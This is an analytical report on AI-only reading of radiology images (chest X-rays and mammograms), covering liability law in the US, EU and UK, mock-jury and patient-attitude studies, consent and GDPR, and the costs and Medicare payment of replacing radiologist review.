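The maker of IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, accepted liability for its diagnoses. That was easier than it would be for a chest X-ray system, because IDx-DR looks for only one disease. Seth, who works for a company that sells AI to radiologists, writes that radiology vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnosis. They can justify this when a radiologist is supposed to check the software's output, but not when they sell AI-only reading.

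The cost could be considerable. If an AI misses something significant in 1 of every 400 films it clears, and 1 in 50 of those misses leads to a payment of $100,000, the manufacturer would need $5 per cleared film to cover them, half what a Canadian radiologist earns for reading a visa applicant's X-ray. The payment figures are invented, but a hospital comparing prices should check whether they include this cover. A manufacturer's willingness to offer it would also be some evidence of how far it trusts its published miss rate.

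### American and European rules

In the United States, the American College of Radiology's practice parameter makes both practices and their qualified end-users responsible and liable for care that involves AI. With AI-only reading, no qualified end-user has seen the image, so only the practice is left to answer for the report. The College warns against using its parameters in litigation, but it also cites an Arizona case in which a judge called such guidelines useful for deciding what duty a doctor owed. The College's draft state law would require a physician to validate each result, which would ensure that the patient had a physician to sue.

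Colorado passed a law in 2026 that apportions fault between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this division covers claims under the state's anti-discrimination law. It might therefore help the man if the AI missed his tumour because it worked less well for people of his ethnicity, but malpractice and product liability law would still govern an ordinary miss.

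The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes AI in most medical devices that need outside certification. The Next Web reports that the EU has postponed this requirement for medical devices until 2 August 2028. Vara presents its monitoring system, ATMON, as the oversight the Act requires.

Whether that is enough depends on what oversight means. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting individual outputs as they appear from monitoring the system over many cases and changing it when necessary. A radiologist who studies audit results and can stop the AI would be doing the second, without reading every image. The ATMON software could help her, but the hospital would still need people who understood its alarms and could act on them. Even full compliance with the Act would not settle who should compensate the man.

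### Britain's signing rule and the National Commission

In Britain, the law would have required a human report on the man's X-ray. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require every study to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator. Nash and colleagues interpret this to mean that the final signature must come from a human operator. The regulations also define a report as a clinical evaluation that covers the implications of the result, which an AI that has only the image may be unable to provide. Because the rule comes from radiation law, it applies to X-rays and CT scans but not to MRI or ultrasound.

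The government has received advice on changing the wider framework. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up a National Commission on AI in healthcare. Its remit included how to distribute legal liability, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

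The National Commission published its blueprint for regulating healthcare AI on 10 September 2026. *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) lists four main proposals: faster access to safe AI, continuous monitoring, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients. None of these determines who is liable for a missed tumour. The Commission also said healthcare professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI (Bone, *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*, 2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026).

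Better monitoring and public safety data would still help patients who sue, because they could find out whether the AI had a known fault when it read their images. Other bodies are working on liability itself. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, published guidance on indemnity and liability for AI to accompany the Commission's report. A taskforce chaired by one of England's most senior judges has been preparing a legal statement on harm from AI.

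### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Keeping a radiologist on every study gives patients a familiar defendant, but the threat of a lawsuit may change how she reads. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied what the jurors heard about AI:

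| What the jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| The AI also found no bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but jurors were much harsher when the AI had been right. They were most lenient when they knew the AI's false omission rate, the share of cleared studies in which it had missed something.

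A follow-up experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether a different way of working would protect the radiologist. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a similar case in which the AI had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. For this protection, a hospital would have its radiologists read scans twice, which would use up more of the time that AI is supposed to save.

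Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, says the legal risk of disagreeing with AI gives radiologists a reason not to. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI's finding may be sued, while the burden of an unnecessary scan falls mostly on the patient and whoever pays for it. This makes her less likely to correct false alarms, and correcting them is one of the best reasons to have her review flagged studies.

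Short written cases can't reproduce a trial, where both sides call experts, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. But jurors don't seem to be the only people who judge doctors more harshly for rejecting AI advice. Tacconelli and colleagues asked Americans and Germans to judge a cancer doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose after the patient came to harm. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, Americans rated accepting an AI's advice to use the standard dose at 5.45 and rejecting it at 4.74. German physicians, who advise courts as experts in such cases, gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31.

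Americans apparently marked down the doctor who rejected that advice for overruling the AI as well as for departing from standard care. They gave 5.16 to a doctor who also used a nonstandard dose, but on the AI's recommendation.

A radiologist had read every scan in both American radiology experiments, so the experiments can't show how a jury would treat a hospital that used AI-only reading. A hospital might also face claims for not using AI. The Royal College wants the national discussion of liability to consider cases where failing to use an AI tool counts as malpractice.

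### What a radiologist's signature is worth

Seth argues that removing the radiologist also removes the clear chain of accountability, leaving the hospital, the doctor and the vendor to argue over who is responsible. This fairly describes the patient's situation. A radiologist's signature would give him someone who had a duty to look at his film and could be asked why she called it normal. Knowing she could be asked may also make her look more carefully.

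But a radiologist can only be careful if she has time. Suppose a hospital asks her to sign 600 AI-cleared chest X-rays an hour, or one every six seconds. At the miss rate in the British silent trial, one or two of those films would contain a significant finding. She would probably approve most of these misses, since every film reached her marked normal. The patients would have someone to sue but little more protection than with AI-only reading.

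Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm they cannot prevent. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The radiologist takes the blame for an error, and the hospital and manufacturer have less reason to fix the process that produced it.

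A radiologist's signature means more when she has enough time to read the film properly and can overrule the AI without defending herself each time. Hospitals could check whether signatures protect patients by adding to the radiologists' usual work a few old films that the AI had called normal but that are known to show tumours. If radiologists sign nearly all of these as normal, their signatures are not protecting patients.

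A patient can be compensated for a mistake in a report even if no radiologist signed it. In England, a patient normally sues the NHS trust over a hospital radiologist's mistake, and the law could make the trust answer for the AI's reports in the same way. The trust could then recover its costs from the manufacturer under their contract, and the patient would not have to work out whether the software or the scanner was to blame.

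When the AI misses an abnormality, someone should still have to explain the error to the patient and find out whether other patients are at risk. A named radiologist could take responsibility for the service as a whole, including its audits and the threshold at which the AI flags an image as abnormal. She would need access to the AI's records and the authority to switch it off without asking the managers who depend on the savings.

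## What patients accept

The Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports a December 2024 poll in which J.L. Partners asked 1,021 British adults which of several statements about AI and scans was "closest to your view". The largest group, 39%, said a radiologist should examine the scan with AI as a tool. Another 36% wanted AI to work independently and a doctor to check its results afterwards, and 13% wanted doctors to work without AI. Only 5% wanted AI to work without any input from radiologists.

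That question recorded people's first choice, not what they would put up with. The same poll also asked how comfortable people were with AI analysing scans "instead of a human radiologist". According to the Royal College of Radiologists, 37% were comfortable and 35% uncomfortable. A programme considering AI-only reading needs this second kind of figure to estimate how many people would object.

The largest international survey shows a similar gap. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. When asked who should make a diagnosis if an AI were about as accurate as doctors, 4.4% chose the AI alone, while 72.9% wanted AI and physicians to work together and physicians to make the final decision. Yet 42.9% agreed that they would trust "a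 highly accurate AI" to make a vital decision for them. The survey included only hospital patients who were willing to answer, so the results may not represent the general public.

AI gets more support when people have to choose between it and a radiologist. In *Robot-assisted surgery and artificial intelligence-based tumour diagnostics*, a survey of about 1,400 people, 33.6% chose AI to evaluate an image.

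### Women who have mammograms

Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 518 women at a Texas medical centre between February and August 2023 for *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*. *Most Women Are Comfortable With AI-Assisted Mammography* (Thompson, 2025) reports that 71% of these women accepted AI as a backup for a radiologist, but fewer than 5% were comfortable with AI alone.

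In a larger survey from the same university, 74% of 924 patients accepted AI "alone or as a second reader", according to HealthDay's *Most Women Support AI Assistance in Mammogram Interpretation*. The researchers collected some of the answers in the same months of 2023 as the smaller survey. The 74% combines two very different arrangements, and most of these patients presumably had a second reader in mind, so the result may not contradict the smaller survey.

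Eight American practices had collected 3,532 questionnaires from breast imaging patients by October 2024, and most of the women had yet to form an opinion about AI in breast imaging, according to Radiology Business' *Most women have yet to form an opinion about breast imaging AI*.

Singh, Crean and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 1,534 patients at a Dublin breast clinic, half of whom had come about a symptom. About 10% agreed to AI as the only reader of their mammogram and 67% disagreed. Acceptance was higher than in Texas, although women with symptoms might be expected to be more cautious than women at a routine screening. The two surveys asked different questions, however.

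Acceptance also varies by country. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* cites a Swedish study in which women strongly supported even fully autonomous AI decisions, and British, Dutch and Italian studies that found less support. In *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, most women wanted radiologists to read mammograms without any AI.

### What changes the answers

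In the British poll, 76% of people who were very familiar with AI were comfortable with its use in healthcare, compared with 3% of those who were not familiar with it at all. People who like AI may read more about it, so this gap doesn't prove that explaining AI to people would make them more comfortable. The pollsters showed everyone arguments for and against, then asked again, and the overall share who were comfortable was 40% both times. Comfort fell from 56% to 45% among adults under 35 and rose from 26% to 35% among those aged 65 and over.

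In an Australian experiment, Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2025, *Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*) randomly divided 2,063 women into two groups and told one group more about AI's potential benefits. That group had a stronger preference for a radiologist with AI over two radiologists. But the extra information covered only benefits, so the result may reflect persuasion more than understanding.

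The evidence is mixed on whether patients' acceptance of AI depends on how serious the disease is. Busch and colleagues found that 28% of patients would accept AI only for minor illnesses such as a cold, while 34% would accept it even for severe ones such as cancer. They cite an American survey in which 55% of people were comfortable with AI reading a chest X-ray but only 31% with AI diagnosing cancer. They also cite a study of 2,675 people in which severity had no significant effect. Patients' own health made a clearer difference. Half of those in very good health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with about a quarter of those in very poor health.

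In simple polls, the promise of better accuracy does little to make patients prefer AI. Of patients polled in Dublin, 66% would still prefer a radiologist even if AI were more accurate. But they weren't told how much more accurate it would be, and some may not have believed the claim.

A discrete choice experiment measures this better. People choose repeatedly between two invented services that differ in several ways, and researchers calculate how much weight each feature carries. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, did this with 802 Australians eligible for breast screening. They expressed dislike of each arrangement as the number of days sooner that women would need their results to accept it:

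| Instead of two radiologists who both see the AI's results | Days sooner |
|---|---|
| One radiologist and AI | 10 |
| AI clears very-low-risk women, specialists read the rest | 21 |
| AI alone | 39 |

In the model, letting AI clear very-low-risk women lowers a service's score by 0.628, and using AI alone lowers it by 1.153. Australian women wait about 14 days for results, and faster results alone could not make up for either penalty. Cutting the wait to two days adds 0.36. Using an AI that is more accurate than all radiologists, instead of 75% of them, adds another 0.55. The combined gain of 0.91 outweighs the penalty for letting AI clear very-low-risk women, but not the penalty for using AI alone.

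Who owned the algorithm mattered even more to women than whether AI cleared mammograms without a radiologist. They would wait 28 extra days for an algorithm owned by the Australian health department instead of a profit-making international company. A screening programme might therefore gain more acceptance by using a publicly owned algorithm than by having radiologists read every mammogram.

These averages combine groups with very different views. About 40% of the women cared most about accuracy and had no significant objection to AI alone. Another 42% strongly opposed it, and the remaining 18% were especially concerned about foreign ownership and whether the AI's training data represented all women. This last group disliked AI clearing even more than AI alone, perhaps because only some women would get a specialist.

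Women also care who is held responsible for mistakes. *AI and breast screening* (Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the other Australian experiment did not want AI developers alone to be responsible. In Dublin, 74% would hold both the radiologist and the software developer accountable for an error they made together. Making the manufacturer solely liable might simplify claims, but it would go against these patients' preferences.

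### What women have done

The best evidence of how patients behave comes from American clinics that sell an AI reading as an extra. RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024) reports that more than a third of women across ten practices chose to pay for it. Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service* gives a later estimate of about 40%, from the imaging company RadNet.

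Women are less enthusiastic in surveys. Grayson Baird, who also worked on the mock-jury experiments, asked 2,534 American women whether they would pay for an additional AI reading. At $50, 24.4% said yes, according to AuntMinnie's *Accuracy, ads influence women's willingness to pay for AI mammography*. That figure includes women who had seen the AI's error rates, which clinics are unlikely to advertise. Among women who had seen an advertisement, 26.5% said they would pay, averaged over prices of up to $500.

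These women were buying AI in addition to a radiologist, so their purchases are weak evidence of whether they would give the radiologist up. A better test would be to offer a radiologist's reading, for the same $40, to women whose mammograms AI had cleared, and count how many paid.

Patients with diabetes already accept AI-only eye screening, but many of them would otherwise have had no examination. Pearce and colleagues note that few women have dropped out of breast screening trials that used AI, but in the largest of these, MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. There is therefore still little direct evidence of how many women would attend if AI alone read their mammograms.

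### Consent and labels

Patients mostly want to know when AI is involved. AuntMinnie's *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader* describes a survey in which only 4% thought radiologists could use AI for a report without disclosing it, and 54% wanted to give written consent. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites experiments in which patients reacted badly to undisclosed AI but accepted AI more readily when a physician endorsed and explained it.

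Nash and colleagues would label reports as AI-generated, but that phrase could also describe a draft that a radiologist has checked. A clearer label would state that AI reported the image as normal and that no radiologist has looked at it, and explain how to request a radiologist's reading.

Whether the label should include a miss rate is harder to decide. In Baird's experiment, 25.3% of women who saw good accuracy rates would pay for AI, but only 14.2% of those who saw good error rates. Accuracy and error rates describe the same performance, so much of this difference may come from the wording. A fair label would also give the radiologists' miss rate, because patients may otherwise compare the AI with a radiologist who never makes mistakes. Only 19% of Pearce's participants already knew that 8 or 9 in 10,000 women with a clear screening result are diagnosed with breast cancer within two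 years.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation also requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and explain the logic behind them. Nash and colleagues count a clinical diagnosis as a significant decision.

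In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A hospital could argue that the AI only reports on a chest X-ray and the patient's doctor makes the decision, but the ruling weakens that defence. The defence is weaker still in breast screening, where usually no doctor considers the result before the woman receives it. Having someone sign the result without properly reviewing it would not solve the problem, because European regulators expect human involvement to be meaningful.

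For decisions that use health data, Article 22 requires either the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows the decision for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards for the patient. This is stricter than the right to opt out that Nash and colleagues describe, because a patient who simply doesn't object has not given explicit consent. A European programme that used AI to clear mammograms by default would therefore probably need legislation. Britain relaxed its version of these rules in 2025 but kept strict limits on decisions that use health data.

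### The cost of an opt-out

In the British poll, 34% of people ranked the ability to opt out of AI among their three most important considerations. The cost to a programme depends on how many would use it. In England, AI that cleared 70% of women would save about 3 million readings a year. The table assumes that women who refuse AI clearing are as likely as others to have a mammogram that AI could clear:

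| Women who allow AI clearing | Readings saved a year |
|---|---|
| All | 3.0 million |
| 95%, if 5% opt out | 2.9 million |
| 58%, if a group as large as Pearce's "AI averse" women opts out | 1.7 million |
| 33%, if the programme needs explicit consent and a third give it | 1.0 million |

Even if many women opted out, the programme would keep much of the saving, but it would have to employ enough readers for everyone who might opt out. Opt-outs could rise suddenly after news of a missed cancer. The programme would also have to record each woman's choice and make sure the software followed it.

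Women who opt out of AI-only reading could still help with monitoring if they let AI read their mammograms in the background. Comparing its results with their radiologists' findings would show some of what the AI would have missed. This would not replace a random audit, because women who refuse AI-only reading may differ from those who accept it.

### If the reader patients prefer is less accurate

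Many women would want a radiologist to review an AI's normal results even if a trial showed that the review made those results slightly less accurate, as some experiments suggest it could.

One argument for providing it is that patients may value things other than accuracy. Busch and colleagues found that 70% preferred an AI whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate but opaque one. Woode and colleagues varied accuracy separately from who read the mammogram, and women still preferred a radiologist with AI to AI alone. They seem either to have wanted the radiologist for another reason or to have doubted the accuracy figures. Doubt is reasonable when the hospital reporting the figures also saves money by using AI. AuntMinnie's *Public trust in medical AI use low* reports that few Americans trust health systems to use AI responsibly.

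The counterargument is that most patients want accuracy above all. In the British poll, 63% ranked accuracy and reliability among their top three considerations, more than chose anything else. If a radiologist's review adds more mistakes than it removes, it doesn't help a woman who wants it to catch the AI's mistakes. She may also know little about the present system, since only 21% of Pearce's participants knew that two radiologists read each mammogram. And in a public programme, a radiologist who reviews her images has less time for other patients.

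A woman's preference is a good reason to let her have a radiologist's reading, as long as she knows it may be less accurate, but a much weaker reason to provide one for women who haven't asked.

A fall in attendance could change that judgement. In the Norwegian study, AI clearing would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. If 2.7% of women stopped attending because of AI, and their risk was average, the programme would miss about the same number of additional cancers. Pearce and colleagues predicted a 5.3% fall in uptake from replacing one of two radiologists with AI, and women disliked AI clearing about twice as much as that change. People don't always do what they predict in surveys, so a programme should introduce AI clearing at a few sites first and compare their attendance with that of other sites.

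## What radiologist review costs and who would pay for AI-only reading

A programme that offers every woman a radiologist's review can express the cost as an amount per error averted. This is the total cost of the readings divided by the net number of errors averted, meaning those radiologists correct minus those they introduce. If a reading costs $10 and review averts one net error in every 10,000 readings, each averted error costs $100,000.

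In the terms of the accuracy condition, the AI errs on a share e of studies, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share w of its correct readings. Then

price per error averted = cost of a reading ÷ [e × c − (1 − e) × w]

Medicare's fees give a rough idea of the cost. Medicare sets the fee for each service by multiplying its relative value units by a dollar amount, which will be $32.63 in 2027, according to Kent, in *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*. In recent fee schedules, reading a chest X-ray was worth roughly 0.3 units and reading a screening mammogram roughly one unit. At the 2027 rate, that is about $10 for the X-ray and about $33 for the mammogram. Canadian radiologists are paid close to $10 for reading a visa applicant's film.

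Suppose a radiologist corrects 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns only 0.2% of its correct readings. The price then depends on how good the AI is:

| AI's error rate | Net errors averted per 100,000 readings | Price per error, chest X-ray | Price per error, mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,810 | $550 | $1,800 |
| 1% | 202 | $5,000 | $16,000 |
| 0.6% | 41 | $24,000 | $80,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 | $1 million | $3.3 million |
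| 0.4% | None (review adds 39) | Undefined | Undefined |

When the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.6%, the price rises about fivefold because the radiologist has fewer errors to correct but overturns almost as many correct readings as before. Just below 0.5%, the radiologist introduces as many errors as they correct. At lower rates, the price is undefined because the hospital would be paying for additional mistakes.

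### The price of finding what the AI missed

The table weights a false alarm and a missed cancer equally. A hospital may care more about the cost of finding the serious disease among the studies the AI clears.

Reading all 12,422 chest X-rays that the AI would have cleared in the British silent trial would cost about $124,000 at $10 a film, or about $4,000 for each of the 31 significant findings. That is cheap for catching an early lung cancer but expensive for catching something the patient's doctor would have found a week later.

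For mammograms, the Norwegian study suggests that about 3.5 in 10,000 women cleared by AI would have a cancer that radiologists could have found. If radiologists read all of these women's mammograms at $33 each, the cost would be about $94,000 per cancer found. If they also recalled 1% of the women unnecessarily, at an assumed $200 per recall, the cost would rise to about $100,000. For many of the women with cancer, the benefit would be an earlier diagnosis, since their cancer would eventually be found without the review.

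A hospital might find more disease if its radiologists spent the same hours rechecking finished reports with AI instead of reading cleared films. At the three minutes per film reported from Leiden, radiologists would need about 620 hours to read the British trial's cleared films, or 20 hours per significant finding. The outside radiologist who used AI to recheck finished reports found a relevant omission about every six minutes. The comparison is rough, partly because other radiologists had already read the rechecked films. But that probably doesn't account for a nearly 200-fold difference, which suggests that reading every cleared film is a poor use of a radiologist's time.

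### A salaried reader costs less

By the earlier estimate, letting AI clear mammograms would save England's breast screening programme about 3 million readings a year, or 5,800 for each cancer missed. Those 5,800 readings would cost about $190,000 at American fees, but Medicare's fee is a poor guide to the cost of a reading in a service that pays radiologists salaries.

But if an English reader takes a minute over each mammogram and costs the health service £100 an hour, finding one of those cancers would cost about £10,000. Radiologists in the study of reader bias averaged only 21 seconds per examination, and at that speed the cost would be lower. At these prices, many people would want England to keep having readers check the mammograms that an AI could clear.

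England is short of readers as well as money. Three million one-minute readings take 50,000 hours, the work of about 30 full-time people. If those people could otherwise report CT scans that have been waiting for weeks, review prolongs those delays, and the readers' salaries don't reflect the resulting harm to patients. The £10,000 figure is therefore more realistic for a country with plenty of radiologists than for one with a severe shortage, where it is too low.

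### Review that pays for itself

Reviewing flagged studies can save money. In the earlier screening example, a radiologist who reviewed 3,065 flagged mammograms spared 2,673 healthy women further tests. Her review would cost about $101,000 at $33 a reading and avoid about $535,000 in further tests at $200 per woman.

She would make this saving but also dismiss about five cancers by mistake. Even so, the financial case for AI-only reading is much stronger when the AI only clears normal studies than when it issues every result.

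### What AI-only reading would cost

A hospital that stops reading cleared studies has new bills to pay. It has to buy the AI, audit its work and cover claims for what it misses. The table shows how much of the radiologist's fee would be left. It assumes that the AI costs $1 for each study it reads, that radiologists audit 5% of cleared studies, and that one significant miss in 50 leads to a payment of $100,000:

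| Per cleared study | Chest X-ray | Mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of studies cleared | 20% | 70% |
| Radiologist's fee saved | $10.00 | $33.00 |
| Cost of the AI | $5.00 | $1.43 |
| Cost of the audit | $0.50 | $1.65 |
| Cost of liability cover | $5.00 | $0.70 |
| Amount left | −$0.50 | $29.22 |

The AI costs $5 per cleared chest X-ray because the hospital pays for it to read five films for every one it clears. An AI with higher specificity would be worth much more, even if it missed as much disease. Insurance cover for chest X-rays is expensive because the miss rate is higher. It is fair here to count all of that cover as a new cost, because Medicare's fee includes something for the radiologist's own malpractice insurance.

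The result for mammograms is less sensitive to these guesses. If one missed cancer in ten led to a payment of $500,000, insurance would cost $17.50 per mammogram and the hospital would still save about $12. The price of the AI matters more. American women pay about $40 to have AI read their mammograms in addition to a radiologist, which is more than Medicare pays the radiologist. A hospital that paid that much for AI-only reading would lose money on every mammogram.

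Monitoring also has fixed costs that fall heavily on small hospitals. The five British sites would each have cleared about 2,500 chest X-rays a year, saving $25,000 at American fees. That would not pay for a half-time employee to check for drift. A national monitoring system would spread this cost over many hospitals.

### A model of three strategies

Estimates of the cost of AI-only mammography still have to come from models, because screening programmes have been able to buy a certified product only since September 2026. *Cost-efficient mammography* compares radiologists alone, AI alone and delegation, in which the AI decides some cases and leaves the others to radiologists. Using data from a large competition between AI systems, the researchers found that delegation was the cheapest strategy for a healthcare provider, cutting costs by up to about 30% compared with radiologists alone.

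The answer depended on how common cancer was, how likely a missed cancer was to lead to a lawsuit, and how well the AI performed. When cancer is rare, AI-only reading is expensive if the AI raises many false alarms, because nearly all the women it recalls are healthy. When lawsuits are costly, the provider has more reason to pay a radiologist to look for cancers the AI might miss.

This kind of model is useful to a hospital's finance director, but it values a missed cancer mainly by its cost to the provider. A woman who never sues adds little to that cost, however much she suffers from a late diagnosis. A public programme should count her lost years of life as well as the legal bill, and doing so would favour whichever strategy found the most cancers. Better AI would also change the ranking, because a system with fewer false alarms would need less help from radiologists.

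### Who gets the fee

Under Medicare's fee schedule, an imaging bill can include a technical component for taking the image and a professional component for interpreting it. If AI alone cleared a mammogram, the hospital could still bill for taking it, but no physician could bill the $33 fee for reading it.

A private radiology group would lose that income, and Medicare would save it. According to AuntMinnie's *Can radiology AI save itself?*, AI that saves radiologists' time appeals most to hospitals and practices that employ their radiologists. With AI-only reading, even an employer may gain little, because it saves some of a radiologist's time but gives up the fee she would have earned. It gains only if she spends that time on another paid study, which she often could, given the long queues for CT and MRI.

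American hospitals have little reason to adopt AI-only reading unless Medicare and private insurers pay for the AI's work. Mousa reports that medical insurers have been reluctant to cover fully autonomous radiology models. Many of the American Medical Association's billing codes for AI on medical images are also temporary ones for new technology. A permanent code doesn't guarantee payment, but without one a hospital can't count on being paid from year to year. Even if insurers paid, hospitals couldn't use AI-only reading for mammograms, because federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret them.

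There is a precedent in eye care, where Medicare can pay for a diagnosis that no physician has made. Since 2021, doctors' offices have had a permanent billing code, 92229, for AI that examines photographs of the retina and issues its own report. Medicare set a national rate of roughly $45 for it in 2022, with nothing included for a physician's interpretation.

The retinopathy code was politically easier because most of the doctors' offices that bought the software had never been able to examine their patients' retinas. The code gave them new income and took little from anyone else. A similar code for mammograms would replace a fee that radiologists already earn. It would also have to pay less than the retinopathy code's $45, which covers taking the photographs as well as analysing them. Paying $45 for analysis alone would cost Medicare more than paying a radiologist does.

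### Medicare's rules for 2027

Medicare's proposed payment rules for 2027 would bring AI closer to regular payment but do not settle what AI-only reading would earn. In July 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed to classify some software used in hospital outpatient departments as "Software as a Medical Service". Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* explains that this software would stay temporarily in payment groups for new technology, with a label that would let hospitals receive separate payment for it. Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) calls these measures interim and reports that CMS promised a more developed plan the following year.

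CMS finalised its 2027 outpatient payment rule in early November (Muoio, 2026, *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*). Medicare now recognises software as a medical service for payment purposes, but there is no standard way to pay for medical AI, and officials are still working out what some of these services are worth (Bettelheim, 2026, *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*).

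CMS bases outpatient rates on the charges and costs that hospitals report. In a letter about the proposal, the American College of Radiology (2026) told CMS that most hospitals underreport the cost of this software, so rates based on their claims could be too low. The ACR suggested that hospitals record AI in a separate cost category, but only when the software does something that physicians are not already paid to do. AI that clears mammograms would not qualify, because Medicare already pays radiologists to read them.

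The ACR also asked CMS not to pay twice for the same work. It described companies that had encouraged hospitals to bill for other AI, including tools that only detect or measure, under codes meant for assessing the cancer risk of lung nodules. Double payment is a sound objection to paying extra for assisted reading, because Medicare already pays a radiologist to interpret the scan, but it doesn't apply to AI-only reading, where Medicare would pay for the software instead of the radiologist. If CMS followed the ACR's advice on cost categories, it would collect better data on AI that adds to a radiologist's work than on AI that replaces it.

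Medicare already pays extra for some AI that radiologists supervise. For hospital inpatients, it will pay up to $137.53 per case in fiscal 2027 for a program that flags urgent findings on CT scans of the body, according to the American College of Radiology's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*. That is about four times the fee for reading a mammogram, even though a radiologist still has to read the scan. The payment is a temporary supplement for new technology, and from fiscal 2028 every new applicant will have to show a substantial clinical improvement.

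Medicare is slow to lower physician fees when technology saves work. In 2026, CMS cut the units it assigns to physicians' work by 2.5% for services not paid by time, to reflect greater efficiency, and it plans to repeat the cut every three years, according to the American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2026). At that pace, halving the payment for a radiologist's work would take about 80 years. CMS can revalue individual services faster. But if AI made reading much quicker and CMS didn't respond, Medicare would keep paying for time radiologists no longer spent, a problem Bettelheim also raises.

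In November, CMS also published a roadmap for AI in healthcare. It calls for AI to be "better than today", starts with lower-risk uses and would allow more autonomy if the evidence supported it. The "better than today" standard suits AI-only reading because it compares the AI with existing care. The roadmap also proposes paying for results in areas such as prevention and screening. Paying for results would be awkward for AI that clears normal studies, because nothing happens after a correct clearance. If Medicare paid for each cancer found, a company would earn more by flagging women than by clearing them. A fixed payment for each woman screened, with penalties for missed cancers, would give better incentives.

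### A public programme keeps what it saves

England's breast screening programme employs its readers and loses no professional fee when AI clears a mammogram. The health service can use the readers' freed time for assessment clinics or CT scans. It also bears much of the cost of a missed cancer, because it treats the disease later and pays compensation if the patient wins a claim.

A public programme can therefore weigh most of the costs and savings of AI-only reading within one budget. But in the United States, a hospital might buy the AI, Medicare might save the reading fee, and a different insurer might pay for treatment years later, so they could disagree about whether the software is worth buying.

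The public programme still has to put the saved time to use. If readers spend a few minutes less on each session but the programme needs the same number of them on site, it saves very little. It also has to keep enough staff for audits, opt-outs and days when the AI fails. These costs reduce the saving, but the programme can plan for them without waiting for a billing code.

### Does AI have to replace radiologists to save money?

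One view is that imaging AI makes financial sense only if hospitals eventually employ fewer radiologists. As long as a radiologist reads every study, the hospital pays for both the radiologist and the software. Moriarity, a radiologist who runs a Michigan practice and calls himself an AI optimist, says in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) that current AI creates more work for radiologists.

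Ruthven and Agten argue, as described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Who will get rich out of radiology AI?*, that although radiologists are scarce now, practices would employ fewer of them if AI raised their productivity by orders of magnitude. They say high salaries make this more likely because they increase the reward for automating the work. They also cite the economist James Bessen, who found that automation can create jobs at first, by making a service cheap enough for more people to buy, and then reduce them once that demand is satisfied.

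AI need not replace people to be worth its price while patients are waiting for scans. If AI drafts speed up reporting, as they did at Northwestern Medicine, a practice with a backlog could use the time saved to read more studies and earn more fees. AI can also be worth its price because it finds more cancers, as it did in the MASAI trial. But an American hospital receives no higher reading fee for greater accuracy, so it may struggle to turn this benefit into income.

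The opposing argument is that radiologists cost too little for their replacement to matter. Jack Brunner made this argument about Los Angeles County, which spends under $92 million a year on radiology labour. AI-only reading could save only part of that. If AI clearing normal chest X-rays saved 6% of radiologists' time, as in the earlier British estimate, the county would save at most about $5.5 million a year, before paying for the software.

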